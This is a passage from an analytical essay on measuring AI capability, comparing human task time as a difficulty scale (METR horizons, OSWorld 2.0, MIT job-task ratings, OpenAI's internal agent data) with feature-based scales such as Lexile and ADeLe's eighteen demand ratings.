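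To compare difficulty for people and for AI, the team sorted the tasks by human time and by the average partial score of five AI systems. Human time was short (under 30 minutes), medium (30 minutes to two hours) or long (over two hours). A task was easy for AI if the average score was above 0.7, hard if it was below 0.3, and medium in between.

| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for AI |
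|---|---|
| Over two hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to two hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Longer tasks were harder for AI on average, as METR's method assumes. But only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for AI, and 44.4% were medium. XLANG Lab attributes this to perception and interaction. A person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an AI system that works from screenshots may click where the pop-up was in its last screenshot. A person can also see at a glance whether an edited video looks right, which an AI system often can't do. XLANG Lab concludes that the link between human time and AI success on software tasks carries over only partly to computer use.

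The figure for short tasks is less reliable than it looks. The shares of 11.1% and 44.4% are one ninth and four ninths, and only about 30% of all the tasks take an hour or less, so the short group probably contains 9, 18 or 27 tasks. If it contains nine, the 44.4% that are hard are only four tasks. The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat arbitrary, as the team acknowledges.

Human time predicts scores better when we compare the old and new benchmarks as wholes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Its odds of success fell about 20-fold while the median human time rose 48-fold, so each doubling of human time cut the odds by a factor of about 1.7, close to METR's average of 1.8. The comparison is rough because it treats every task as if it had the median length, and because the new benchmark is stricter: a system must pass an average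 of 27 checks to complete a task. Still, the old score, the two median times and METR's slope would have been enough to predict the new score fairly well.

The same calculation gives Claude Opus 4.8 a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes for computer use. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, roughly 40 times as long. Kwa and Cheng had found gaps of 40 to 100 times in 2025, so horizons grew at similar rates in the two domains and the gap hardly closed.

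### When human time fails as a predictor

Human time predicts difficulty for AI when longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, a system completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. Driving fits this model well, since every extra mile is another chance to make a mistake. Kwa and Cheng note that this kind of model, which the philosopher Toby Ord has also discussed, implies that success rates fall exponentially with task length instead of following METR's logistic curve.

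Some tasks take people longer without containing more steps of this kind. A question about an hour-long film may depend on the same two or three scenes as a question about a short clip. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of AI systems quickly finding information in texts that would take most people days to read. If a suite included many such tasks, its long tasks would look easy, the success curve would be too flat, and the horizon could reach days even if the systems couldn't do any other work that takes people days.

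Short tasks can also be hard because they require a skill that AI systems lack. The original OSWorld study examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of them, often after the system had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicking lowers the success rate on tasks of every length, which shortens the time horizon. Fixing it would lengthen the horizon at once, even if the system were no better at keeping track of long tasks. Rapid growth in the horizon in a domain like this may partly come from fixing one weakness.

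The two problems need different checks. Kwa and Cheng's limit of 1.28 detects tasks that are longer but not harder, because the success curve is nearly flat. It can miss an absent skill, because longer tasks that use the skill may still be harder than shorter ones. On computer use in 2025, human times could have ranked the tasks correctly even though the horizons were about 50 times too short by the standard of METR's suite. A 10-minute computer task was about as hard for AI as a software task of more than eight hours. Testing the same AI systems on both kinds of task reveals this gap, so researchers who use human time to join suites from different domains still need to test some systems on both suites to check the result.

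## Human time as the scale for real work

Researchers wrote or chose most of the tasks described so far for testing, usually so that a program could score them. Using time horizons to forecast the effects of AI also requires knowing whether human time predicts AI success on the work people do in their jobs. Two large datasets from 2026 provide evidence. Researchers at MIT asked experienced workers to judge AI output on tasks from their occupations, and OpenAI estimated how often AI systems completed the tasks that its own researchers gave them. Success hardly depends on human time in the MIT data, but in OpenAI's data it falls as tasks take people longer, about as steeply as on METR's tasks.

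### What test tasks leave out

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues list five ways real work differs from their tasks. Each difference probably makes METR's horizons overstate the length of real tasks that AI can complete.

| Real work | METR's tasks | Why the horizon may be too long |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely has automatic scoring | A program scores each attempt | A precise target is easier to hit, and developers can train on similar tasks |
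| Involves other people or AI systems | The AI system mostly works alone | It never has to notice that a colleague has misunderstood something |
| Has limited resources | Limits are loose | The system can waste computing time and still pass |
| Changes while the work goes on | The environment mostly stays the same | Plans rarely go out of date |
| Often demands high reliability | Mistakes cost little | The system can break something, repair it and still pass |

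Two of these differences can also make real work easier for the system than a test. A scoring program fails work that is almost right, but a person might accept it after a small correction. Colleagues can also help, for example by answering a question that would otherwise have stopped the system.

Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 63 failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4 repeated actions that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures. AI systems still seemed to struggle when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to search for information, both of which are common in ordinary jobs.

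These differences would leave the doubling time unchanged if they shortened every horizon by the same factor. Progress was as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically. The factor could also shrink as horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to complete their training at about that point. They reason that a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project's background as a new employee does.

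### Workers judge AI output on job tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They collected up to two concrete text versions of each task, 12,078 in all, and had five language models from a pool of 41 respond to each version.

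People with experience of the job judged whether each task was realistic and representative, and the team dropped tasks that failed this check. These workers also estimated how long each task takes, so the human times are not measured times. They rated each response from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 means that the response is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 that it is better than that.

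Most tasks took people between one and ten hours. About 60% of the responses scored at least 7, and success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. METR's average slope would reduce the same 60% rate to about 18%.

They call METR's steep curve a crashing wave, because AI systems go quickly from failing most tasks of a given length to completing most of them. They call a flat curve a rising tide, because success improves by similar amounts at all lengths. In their data, newer leading models did better than older ones by nearly the same amount in log-odds at every task length. Barry's tests on METR's data also favoured a single slope for all systems. The slope therefore changes little from system to system in both datasets, though its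 steepness differs between them.

The slope varied more between occupations. In about half of the job families, a tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds by between 0.14 and 0.39. In the others, the team could not distinguish the effect from zero. The steepest of these slopes is a fifth of METR's. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The figure for repair work depends heavily on the screening, because the models wrote text and did not repair machines.

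### What a flat curve does to a horizon

When the curve is flat, a small change in success moves the 50% horizon a long way. With human time in minutes, the fitted curve for responses that are at least good enough to use is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time)

The log-odds reach zero when log₁₀ of the human time is 1.02 / 0.27, or about 3.8. That is roughly 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The same calculation with the curves for the stricter standards gives very different horizons:

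| Standard for success | Average success | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| At least good enough to use | 60.0% | About 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | About 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27.0% | About 0.2 seconds |

Raising the standard by one point on the rating scale lowers average success by about 10 percentage points and shortens the horizon by a factor of almost 40. That factor has no practical meaning, because the models succeed less than 50% of the time at every task length in the data. Under the loosest standard, the models' horizon is about 3 seconds at 80% success and two and a half working weeks at a lower success rate.

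The curve is so flat that an error of one percentage point in the success rate changes the 50% horizon by about 40%, compared with about 5% at METR's slope. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by only about 1.08, which is far below Kwa and Cheng's minimum of 1.28 and lower than the figure for the video questions they rejected.

The doubling time is also misleading here, because it is shorter on the tasks where success improved more slowly. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figures since 2023. Yet success on tasks of an hour and a half rose only from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by only 0.08, so this gain counts as more than five doublings.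 On METR's tasks, a doubling time of 131 days over the same period of about 15 months would have raised success from 60% to about 92%.

The curve may be flat partly because of errors in the workers' time estimates, which also flatten the curve in METR's data. If those errors are as large as the ones in experts' estimates, the earlier calculation for tasks of 1 to 16 hours suggests that the fitted slope could be only about 0.3 times the true one. The true fall would then be about 0.9 for every tenfold increase in time, still less than half of METR's. Mixing different occupations and models doesn't explain the flatness, because the curve was slightly flatter when the team controlled for them.

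I think the nature of the tasks matters more. A report may take a person four hours to write without involving four hours of steps that each depend on the one before. Mertens and colleagues show that, under one set of assumptions, the slope reflects the number of such dependent steps. METR's longer tasks require a system to act, look at the result and act again, so an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. The judges may also have contributed, because someone who reads a long response without using it can miss errors that a program would often catch by running the result.

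### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's researchers delegate much of their work to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. The company first published success rates by human time in September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It updated them on 18 November in a second report that is also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The November figures count only tasks that an agent completed without human intervention:

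| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Factor by which the longer tasks cut the odds | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last three rows are rough calculations from the first two. They assume that every task in a group takes that group's typical time, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and they extend METR's type of curve to shorter tasks. The results are most useful for estimating the slope. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, and their odds of success are 1.6 to 2 times lower. METR's average factor for a doubling of task length is 1.8, so human time predicts success on these research tasks about as well as it does on METR's.

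In the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would take, without timing anyone, and used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably often the messy ones that METR's suite also lacks. It also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report uses an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so its figures are not a direct continuation of the September ones.

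Without the rule about intervention, the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours in the September report would more than double, because a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful ones. The unaided rate is the better comparison with METR's results, since the systems METR tests also work without help. But a researcher may step in because they have changed their mind, and the session then counts against the agent even if the agent would have finished the original task.

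Success varied much more by type of work than by length. The rates below cover 1 August to 18 October. Those for technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The others come from OpenAI.

| Type of task | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
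| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by broader category, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. Length could explain some of these differences, but probably not all. At METR's slope, the fall from 79% for monitoring runs to 25% for inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, corresponds to a 17-fold increase in human time. It seems unlikely that writing inference code takes people 17 times as long as monitoring a run. More likely, many of these tasks have large residuals.

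This spread makes the trend sensitive to which tasks researchers delegate. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are inference code, the success rates in the table give an overall rate of 36%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and start delegating equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises to 52% even though no agent has improved. Such a shift could explain the whole increase from 23% to 46% only if monitoring's share grew by about 43 percentage points. That would be a very large change in seven months, so some of the improvement is probably real.

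The mix of tasks could also have changed in the opposite direction. According to the September report, researchers hand over higher-level and longer tasks as agents improve, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability. EconoTimes reports the company's warning that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

Other measures of AI's share of research also use hours, but in different ways. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These are hours of machine time, which do not show how long a person would have needed. Anthropic instead weights tasks by human time. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision.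 If Claude led 30 of 40 one-hour tasks and did not lead one 40-hour task, an index weighted like this would give 30 hours out of 80, or 38%, even though Claude led 73% of the tasks. Such an index measures how much work AI takes on, not how its success rate changes with task length.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that data from inside AI companies contradict both the level and the growth of the horizons on METR's chart. By his calculation, the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability indices are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

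Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. Tests that a program can score favour clear-cut tasks, and real work is messier, even in computing. He acknowledges that the charts may be correct about the benchmarks, but he objects to using them to forecast what AI can do in a company. He also concedes that a constant gap would matter little in the long run, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. The argument against the trend therefore depends mainly on the claim about growth.

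The gap in level is large but not surprising. People who know a project work faster, and accounting for this could still leave a factor of three or four. Messiness could explain the rest. At METR's figure of 8 percentage points per messy feature, three more features would lower a system's success rate from 50% to 26%, which at METR's slope is equivalent to making the task 3.4 times as long. This rough calculation doesn't show that these are the actual causes, but known differences between the tasks are big enough to explain the gap without any error in METR's measurements.

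Part of the gap may also come from the conversion. METR's measured 80% horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The 33-fold gap comes from comparing OpenAI's data with an extrapolation to a more capable system. Some of the difference between 12-fold and 33-fold could be real progress since the spring, and some could be error in the extrapolation.

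How fast the horizon grew depends on the success rate used. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose by only about 30% in seven months, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's recent estimates of the doubling time are between three and four and a half months, so the two trends are fairly close at 50%. The 50% horizon grew more than the 80% horizon because success rose faster on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. Both 80% horizons are extrapolations, since they are under two hours and the table has no tasks that short.

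An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than length. Suppose that a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 on sensible tasks, but that some requests are so unclear, or some tools so broken, that nobody could succeed:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 15 minutes |
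| 18% | 1 hour 17 minutes | 3 minutes |

Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and tool errors, but the right size of the adjustment is uncertain, and the table shows that a moderate error in it could change the 80% horizon several-fold. If researchers' requests became more ambitious or less precise over the summer, the 80% horizon could stay the same even as the agents improved.

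The companies' data also have weaknesses that METR's don't. Google published results for only one period, so only OpenAI's data support the claim about growth. Four months is about one doubling on METR's trend, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide a doubling or create the appearance of one. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI's classifier judged the sessions or estimated the human times. METR's scores have their own problems, but METR gives every system the same tasks and scores them with the same program.

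The MIT results are another reason not to treat real work as a single standard that the benchmarks fail to meet. Models released by 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 100 hours when workers judged whether a text was good enough to use. Much stronger agents at OpenAI had a 50% horizon of about two hours in October 2026. The judges, tasks and kind of output all differed, so each set of data can be accurate for the work it covers.

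Naam's warning still applies to anyone who reads a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can delegate, and METR's staff say the same. To test his claim about growth, OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of delegated tasks so that the mix stays constant, have people who know the projects time some of the tasks, and rerun the sample with each new system. An outside reviewer could check the scoring.

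## Scales built on task features: the Lexile reading scale and rated cognitive demands

In OpenAI's data, success varied more with the type of task than with its length. An alternative is to build the scale from what a task demands, using human time as one feature among several or not at all. Schools have used one such scale, Lexile, for decades to match pupils with books, and in 2025 researchers proposed one for AI.

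### Readers and texts on one scale

The Lexile Framework for Reading gives both readers and texts a number on the same scale. The American company MetaMetrics, co-founded by the psychometrician A. Jackson Stenner, developed it from the 1980s onwards. It computes the difficulty of a text from two features:

text difficulty = a × log(average sentence length) − b × (average log word frequency) + c

In the Lexile equation, long sentences and rare words make a text harder. A word's frequency is how often it occurs in a large collection of published writing. Stenner's team chose the weights a and b to reproduce the difficulty of test questions that pupils had already answered. The equation applies the idea behind the linear logistic test model, with sentence length and word frequency as the two covariates.

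The constant c and the unit are arbitrary, as on any item response scale. The team fixed them by giving beginners' reading books an average of 200L and the articles of an encyclopedia an average of 1200L, where L stands for Lexile. A reader's number is the difficulty of the texts on which that reader should answer 75% of comprehension questions correctly. For other texts, the forecast is

log-odds of a correct answer = 1.1 + (reader − text) / 225

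| Text | Forecast comprehension for a 900L reader |
|---|---|
| 650L | 90% |
| 900L | 75% |
| 1150L | 50% |
| 1400L | 25% |

The 75% standard is a convention, like METR's 50%. If the standard were 50%, every reader's number would be about 250L higher, but the gaps between readers would stay the same because the formula uses the same slope for every reader.

Suppose the average pupil at one school answers 75% of questions correctly on passages at 700L, and the average pupil at another does the same on passages at 1000L. The schools share no pupils, passages or questions, but the equation places their average readers 300L apart. It can also forecast how well a pupil will understand a book that no pupil has been tested on. The equation makes linking by overlap unnecessary in principle, but publishers still use overlap to put their own tests on the scale. Many American state tests, for example,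 joined through linking studies in which the same pupils took the state test and a Lexile test.

Stenner and his colleagues compared computed and observed difficulty for 1,780 questions from nine reading tests. They reported an average correlation of about 0.84, or 0.93 after corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of some tests. In *How Accurate Are Lexile Text Measures?* (2006), Stenner, Burdick and colleagues estimated that the difficulty of a passage of about 125 words typically differs from its computed value by 64L. A passage 64L harder than computed would lower a well-matched reader's comprehension from 75% to about 69%. These errors largely cancel out over a whole book.

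A good fit doesn't show that long sentences and rare words cause the difficulty. Splitting "The crops failed because the rain came late" into "The crops failed. The rain came late." lowers the computed difficulty, but the reader then has to infer that the late rain caused the failure. Shuffling the words within each sentence makes a text nearly unreadable but leaves its score unchanged. The equation also doesn't account for difficult ideas in plain language. An appendix to the Common Core, a set of American school standards, points out that the Lexile scale and another common formula both place John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* at the level of seven- to nine-year-olds.

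In *Causal Rasch Models* (2013), Stenner, Fisher and colleagues defend a causal interpretation of the equation. They offer a testable prediction that if a reader improves by some amount and moves to a text that is harder by the same amount, comprehension should stay the same. But this could also hold if sentence length were only correlated with whatever makes ordinary prose hard. A stronger test is to edit one feature of a text, leave the rest alone and see whether comprehension changes as the equation predicts.

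The problem matters most when somebody has a reason to change the feature. An author who wants a lower Lexile number can shorten the sentences, and a benchmark designer who wants a longer task can add routine typing, but neither change affects the difficulty much.

### Eighteen demands per question

Zhou and colleagues replace computed features with ratings of what a question requires. They published their method as a preprint in March 2025, and according to Microsoft's *ADeLe* it has since appeared in the journal Nature. It rates each question on 18 dimensions:

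| Group | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive demands | 11 | Logical reasoning, understanding text, modelling what other people believe |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, applied sciences, everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | Atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume |

Volume, one of the 18 dimensions, is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task. Zhou and colleagues include it because test designers often make questions harder by combining several easy ones. Ten simple additions, scored as correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one addition but require no more quantitative skill. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

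Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10 could answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question, and they used the same rule of thumb for the other dimensions. The levels therefore reflect how rare the required expertise is, a factor METR tries to remove by timing only qualified people.

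They also want ratios between levels to be meaningful, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They interpret this as doubling the level halving the log-odds of success, but the logistic curves they fit do not have this property. For a system with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1 and 2 at level 2, whereas halving would give 1.5. The claim that the levels are equally spaced is therefore easier to defend than the claim about ratios.

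The team collected 16,108 questions from 20 text benchmarks. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one dimension, so rating the whole collection by hand on every dimension would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions instead. For each dimension, it received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 5.

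To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, 50 for each dimension, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled smaller differences by majority. The team measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ones. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.7. Agreement among the three people's first ratings averaged 0.83. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences.

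On a six-level scale, an agreement index of 0.86 still allows a typical difference of about one level between ratings. The raters had also helped develop the method, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would interpret the rubrics the same way. Agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings track difficulty, which has to be tested by how well they predict which questions AI systems get right.

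### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability in one dimension using the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They compute the success rate at each level of that demand, fit a logistic curve, and take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the system's ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge.

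The same system correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If the test contained hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, its score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would stay at 4.3. As with METR's method, the estimate needs no results from other systems.

The method is weakest near the top of the scale, because few questions in the collection are really at level 5. Some systems had estimated abilities above 5, but those estimates depend on the shape of the curve and on an assumption, given half of the total weight in the fit, that success falls to zero at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

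The study profiled 15 language models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate overall. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at solving logical and quantitative problems, identifying relevant information, and modelling other people's beliefs, although only about 300 questions tested this last ability. The results cover models available in early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

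The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires besides the one it is described as testing. The logic questions from a civil service examination, for instance, also require considerable ability in most other dimensions, so a low score on them could come from any of several weaknesses.

### Predicting success on new tasks

The ability profile is meant to explain results. To predict them, the team trained a separate program for each AI system, which learned from the 18 ratings and the guessing number which questions that system would get right. They compared these programs with two alternatives that worked from a question's text. One was a similar program that used an average of numerical representations of the question's words, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

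The table shows the chance that a program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the system got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the system's average accuracy for every question. The scores are averaged over the 15 systems, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 18 ratings and guessing number | Average of word representations | Fine-tuned Llama model |
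|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures, though training with them took four seconds per system on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics card. On unfamiliar tasks from new benchmarks, the probabilities based on ratings were more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the alternatives.

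The first alternative is a weak baseline, because averaging over words discards their order. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more informative. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.75 and the fine-tuned model 0.69. That lead is useful, but the ratings still put a quarter of success-failure pairs in the wrong order. They scored only 0.71 for o1, the strongest system. Zhou and colleagues think that a collection with more varied and harder questions would help.

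### A ten-minute task with one high demand

Two questions from the collection show why volume alone is not enough to measure difficulty. GPT-4o rated both 2 for volume, meaning that they take people roughly the same time. One, a medical question about a 58-year-old man, is rated 5 for applied-science knowledge and 4 for natural science. The other, about a person called Baron Todd, has no rating above 3.

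In a hypothetical example, a specialist needs ten minutes to choose a safe drug dose for a patient with a rare kidney disease. The task is rated 5 for applied-science knowledge, 3 for logical reasoning, and low on other demands. Two AI systems each have a time horizon of ten minutes. One is a large model that answers with little reasoning, and the other is a small model that reasons at length.

For simplicity, let a system's log-odds of success equal its ability minus the demand in whichever dimension it has the least to spare:

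| | Large model | Small reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in applied-science knowledge | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ability in logical reasoning | 3.5 | 5 |
| Chance of success predicted from human time | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success predicted from the profile | 62% | 12% |
| The same with a reference book that lowers the knowledge demand to 3 | 62% | 50% |

Human time gives both systems the same chance of success, because it doesn't measure which abilities the ten minutes of work require. The profile shows that the small model will probably fail because it lacks knowledge. It also predicts that a reference book would help the small model but not the large one, whose narrowest margin is in reasoning.

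Task residuals cannot capture this difference because they are the same for every system, and the correlation between runs in Nguyen and Fithian's model does not show which system will do better. A profile can capture it if the ratings and abilities are accurate, but it requires 18 numbers per system instead of one, in units that few people understand.

### Letting the data suggest the features

Stenner's team picked two features, and Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics based on research in psychology and AI. Cui and colleagues instead had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro propose features by comparing questions that their Rasch model had rated easy or hard. They repeatedly showed it either five pairs of one easy and one hard question or a group of 20 easy and 20 hard questions, and asked what made the hard ones harder.

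A second AI model judged which proposed features each question had. The team kept the features that were most consistently useful for predicting difficulty on a separate set of questions. Three from a benchmark of school word problems give an idea of the results:

| Feature of the problem | Share of questions | Extra difficulty (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs several steps that use earlier results | 51% | 1.5 |
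| Requires deriving a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.0 |
| The official answer contains an error | 1% | 3.7 |

A model that solves 80% of the problems without the first feature should solve about 47% of those with it, because the feature adds 1.5 to the difficulty. Each difficulty figure is a simple difference between questions with and without the feature, so part of it may be due to other features that tend to occur in the same questions.

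The first feature is close to what Rein thinks human time measures, which is the number of steps that depend on one another. Human time would not reflect the third feature, because a person takes no longer to solve a problem correctly when the answer key is wrong. That feature seems to apply to only about two test questions, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

The method worked less well on WinoGrande, the set of questions about pronouns. None of its five leading features had a large effect, and the interval around one estimate included zero. Across the three benchmarks Cui and colleagues studied, the discovered features predicted the difficulty of new questions about as well as, or better than, models trained to predict it from the text. Adding the features to those models improved their predictions.

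Cui and colleagues also edited questions to add or remove one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and report that difficulty moved in the expected direction. This kind of test would answer the Lexile scale's critics. It gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation does, although an edit that adds a reasoning step may also lengthen the text or change its wording.

### Difficulty levels assigned by people

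Some benchmarks include difficulty ratings. In MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, people assigned each problem a level from 1 to 5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) compares these levels with difficulty for AI on 500 of the problems. It estimates difficulty for AI from the results of 140 language models released between July 2023 and September 2025.

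The median difficulty for AI generally rose with the human level, both overall and within subjects. Exceptions included level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Difficulty also varied more within the higher levels, so a high level predicts the difficulty of a particular problem less accurately. Qu and colleagues suggest that people and AI systems may perceive difficulty differently, especially for hard problems.

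Their measure of difficulty differs slightly from the one used in earlier sections. They fit the two-parameter model as slope times ability plus an "easiness" term, and use the negative of that term as difficulty. In the earlier notation this is S × D, the slope multiplied by the difficulty. Two problems that a system of the same ability would solve half the time can therefore get different values if their slopes differ, which may explain some of the spread.

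Human difficulty levels are easy to use when a benchmark already has them, and these results suggest that they put groups of problems in roughly the right order. But like AISI's expertise levels, they have a weakness as an anchor, because nobody knows whether the step from level 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

### Asking AI how hard a question is

If AI systems could judge a question's difficulty from its text, they could place new tasks on a scale before anyone attempted them. Researchers have tested this ability mostly on exam questions, where they can compare the systems' judgments with the difficulty measured from thousands of people's answers.

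In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving examination from 1 to 10. They took the true difficulties from the official item response parameters. Even with the best of several prompts for each model, the rank correlation between estimated and true difficulty was between 0.10 and 0.37, so the highest correlation accounted for only about 14% of the variation in rank.

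Every model also rated the questions as too easy. Most models' ratings were about one point too low on average, while those from GPT-4o were off by nearly two points and those from OpenAI's o3 by about three. Guessing the average difficulty for every question therefore gave smaller errors than any model's ratings. Adding a constant to a model's estimates corrects this bias but leaves their order unchanged. The test conditions were also unfavourable, because Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced pictures with written descriptions that contained some errors.

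Comparing questions in pairs works better than rating them one at a time. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six models that institutions can run on their own computers which of two questions examinees would find harder. The questions came from two American medical licensing examinations, 667 from the one for physicians and 528 from the one for physician assistants. Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and the models saw every pair in both orders.

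The team combined the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. It has the same form as the Rasch model, but one question takes the place of the test-taker:

log-odds that question 1 is judged harder than question 2 = D₁ − D₂

The comparisons put all the questions on one scale without using any examinee's answers. With the best judge, the rank correlation with the true difficulty was 0.35 for direct ratings and 0.42 for comparisons on the physicians' questions, and 0.41 and 0.44 on the others. Ten to 15 comparisons per question usually gave about 95% of the performance of 40. More comparisons did not make up for a poor judge.

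Xiong and colleagues also had 13 models answer the questions, on the theory that questions on which models are uncertain may be hard for people. The probability a model assigned to the correct answer was more informative than whether it answered correctly. Combining this evidence with comparisons and simple features such as question length raised the correlations on new questions to 0.45 and 0.49, but the gain over using only comparisons and simple features was within the margin of error. A single direct rating from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well, at 0.44 and 0.49.

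These results are compatible with the good agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters in the work of Zhou and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Judging whether a question requires graduate-level biology means applying a written description to a text. Judging how many examinees will fail it also requires knowing what they have studied, which mistakes they tend to make and how tempting they find the wrong answers. For an AI test-taker, the corresponding facts are its training and typical errors. Zhou and colleagues do not ask GPT-4o to guess these, because their predictor learns them from the system's results on other questions.

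## How the choice of anchor changes the trend

Two research groups with the same record of which AI systems completed which tasks can report different speeds of progress if one measures the systems' ability in human completion time and the other in the price of the work. The difference comes from the conversion function, the curve that turns the anchor (here, time or price) into difficulty for AI.

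### From gains in ability to doubling times

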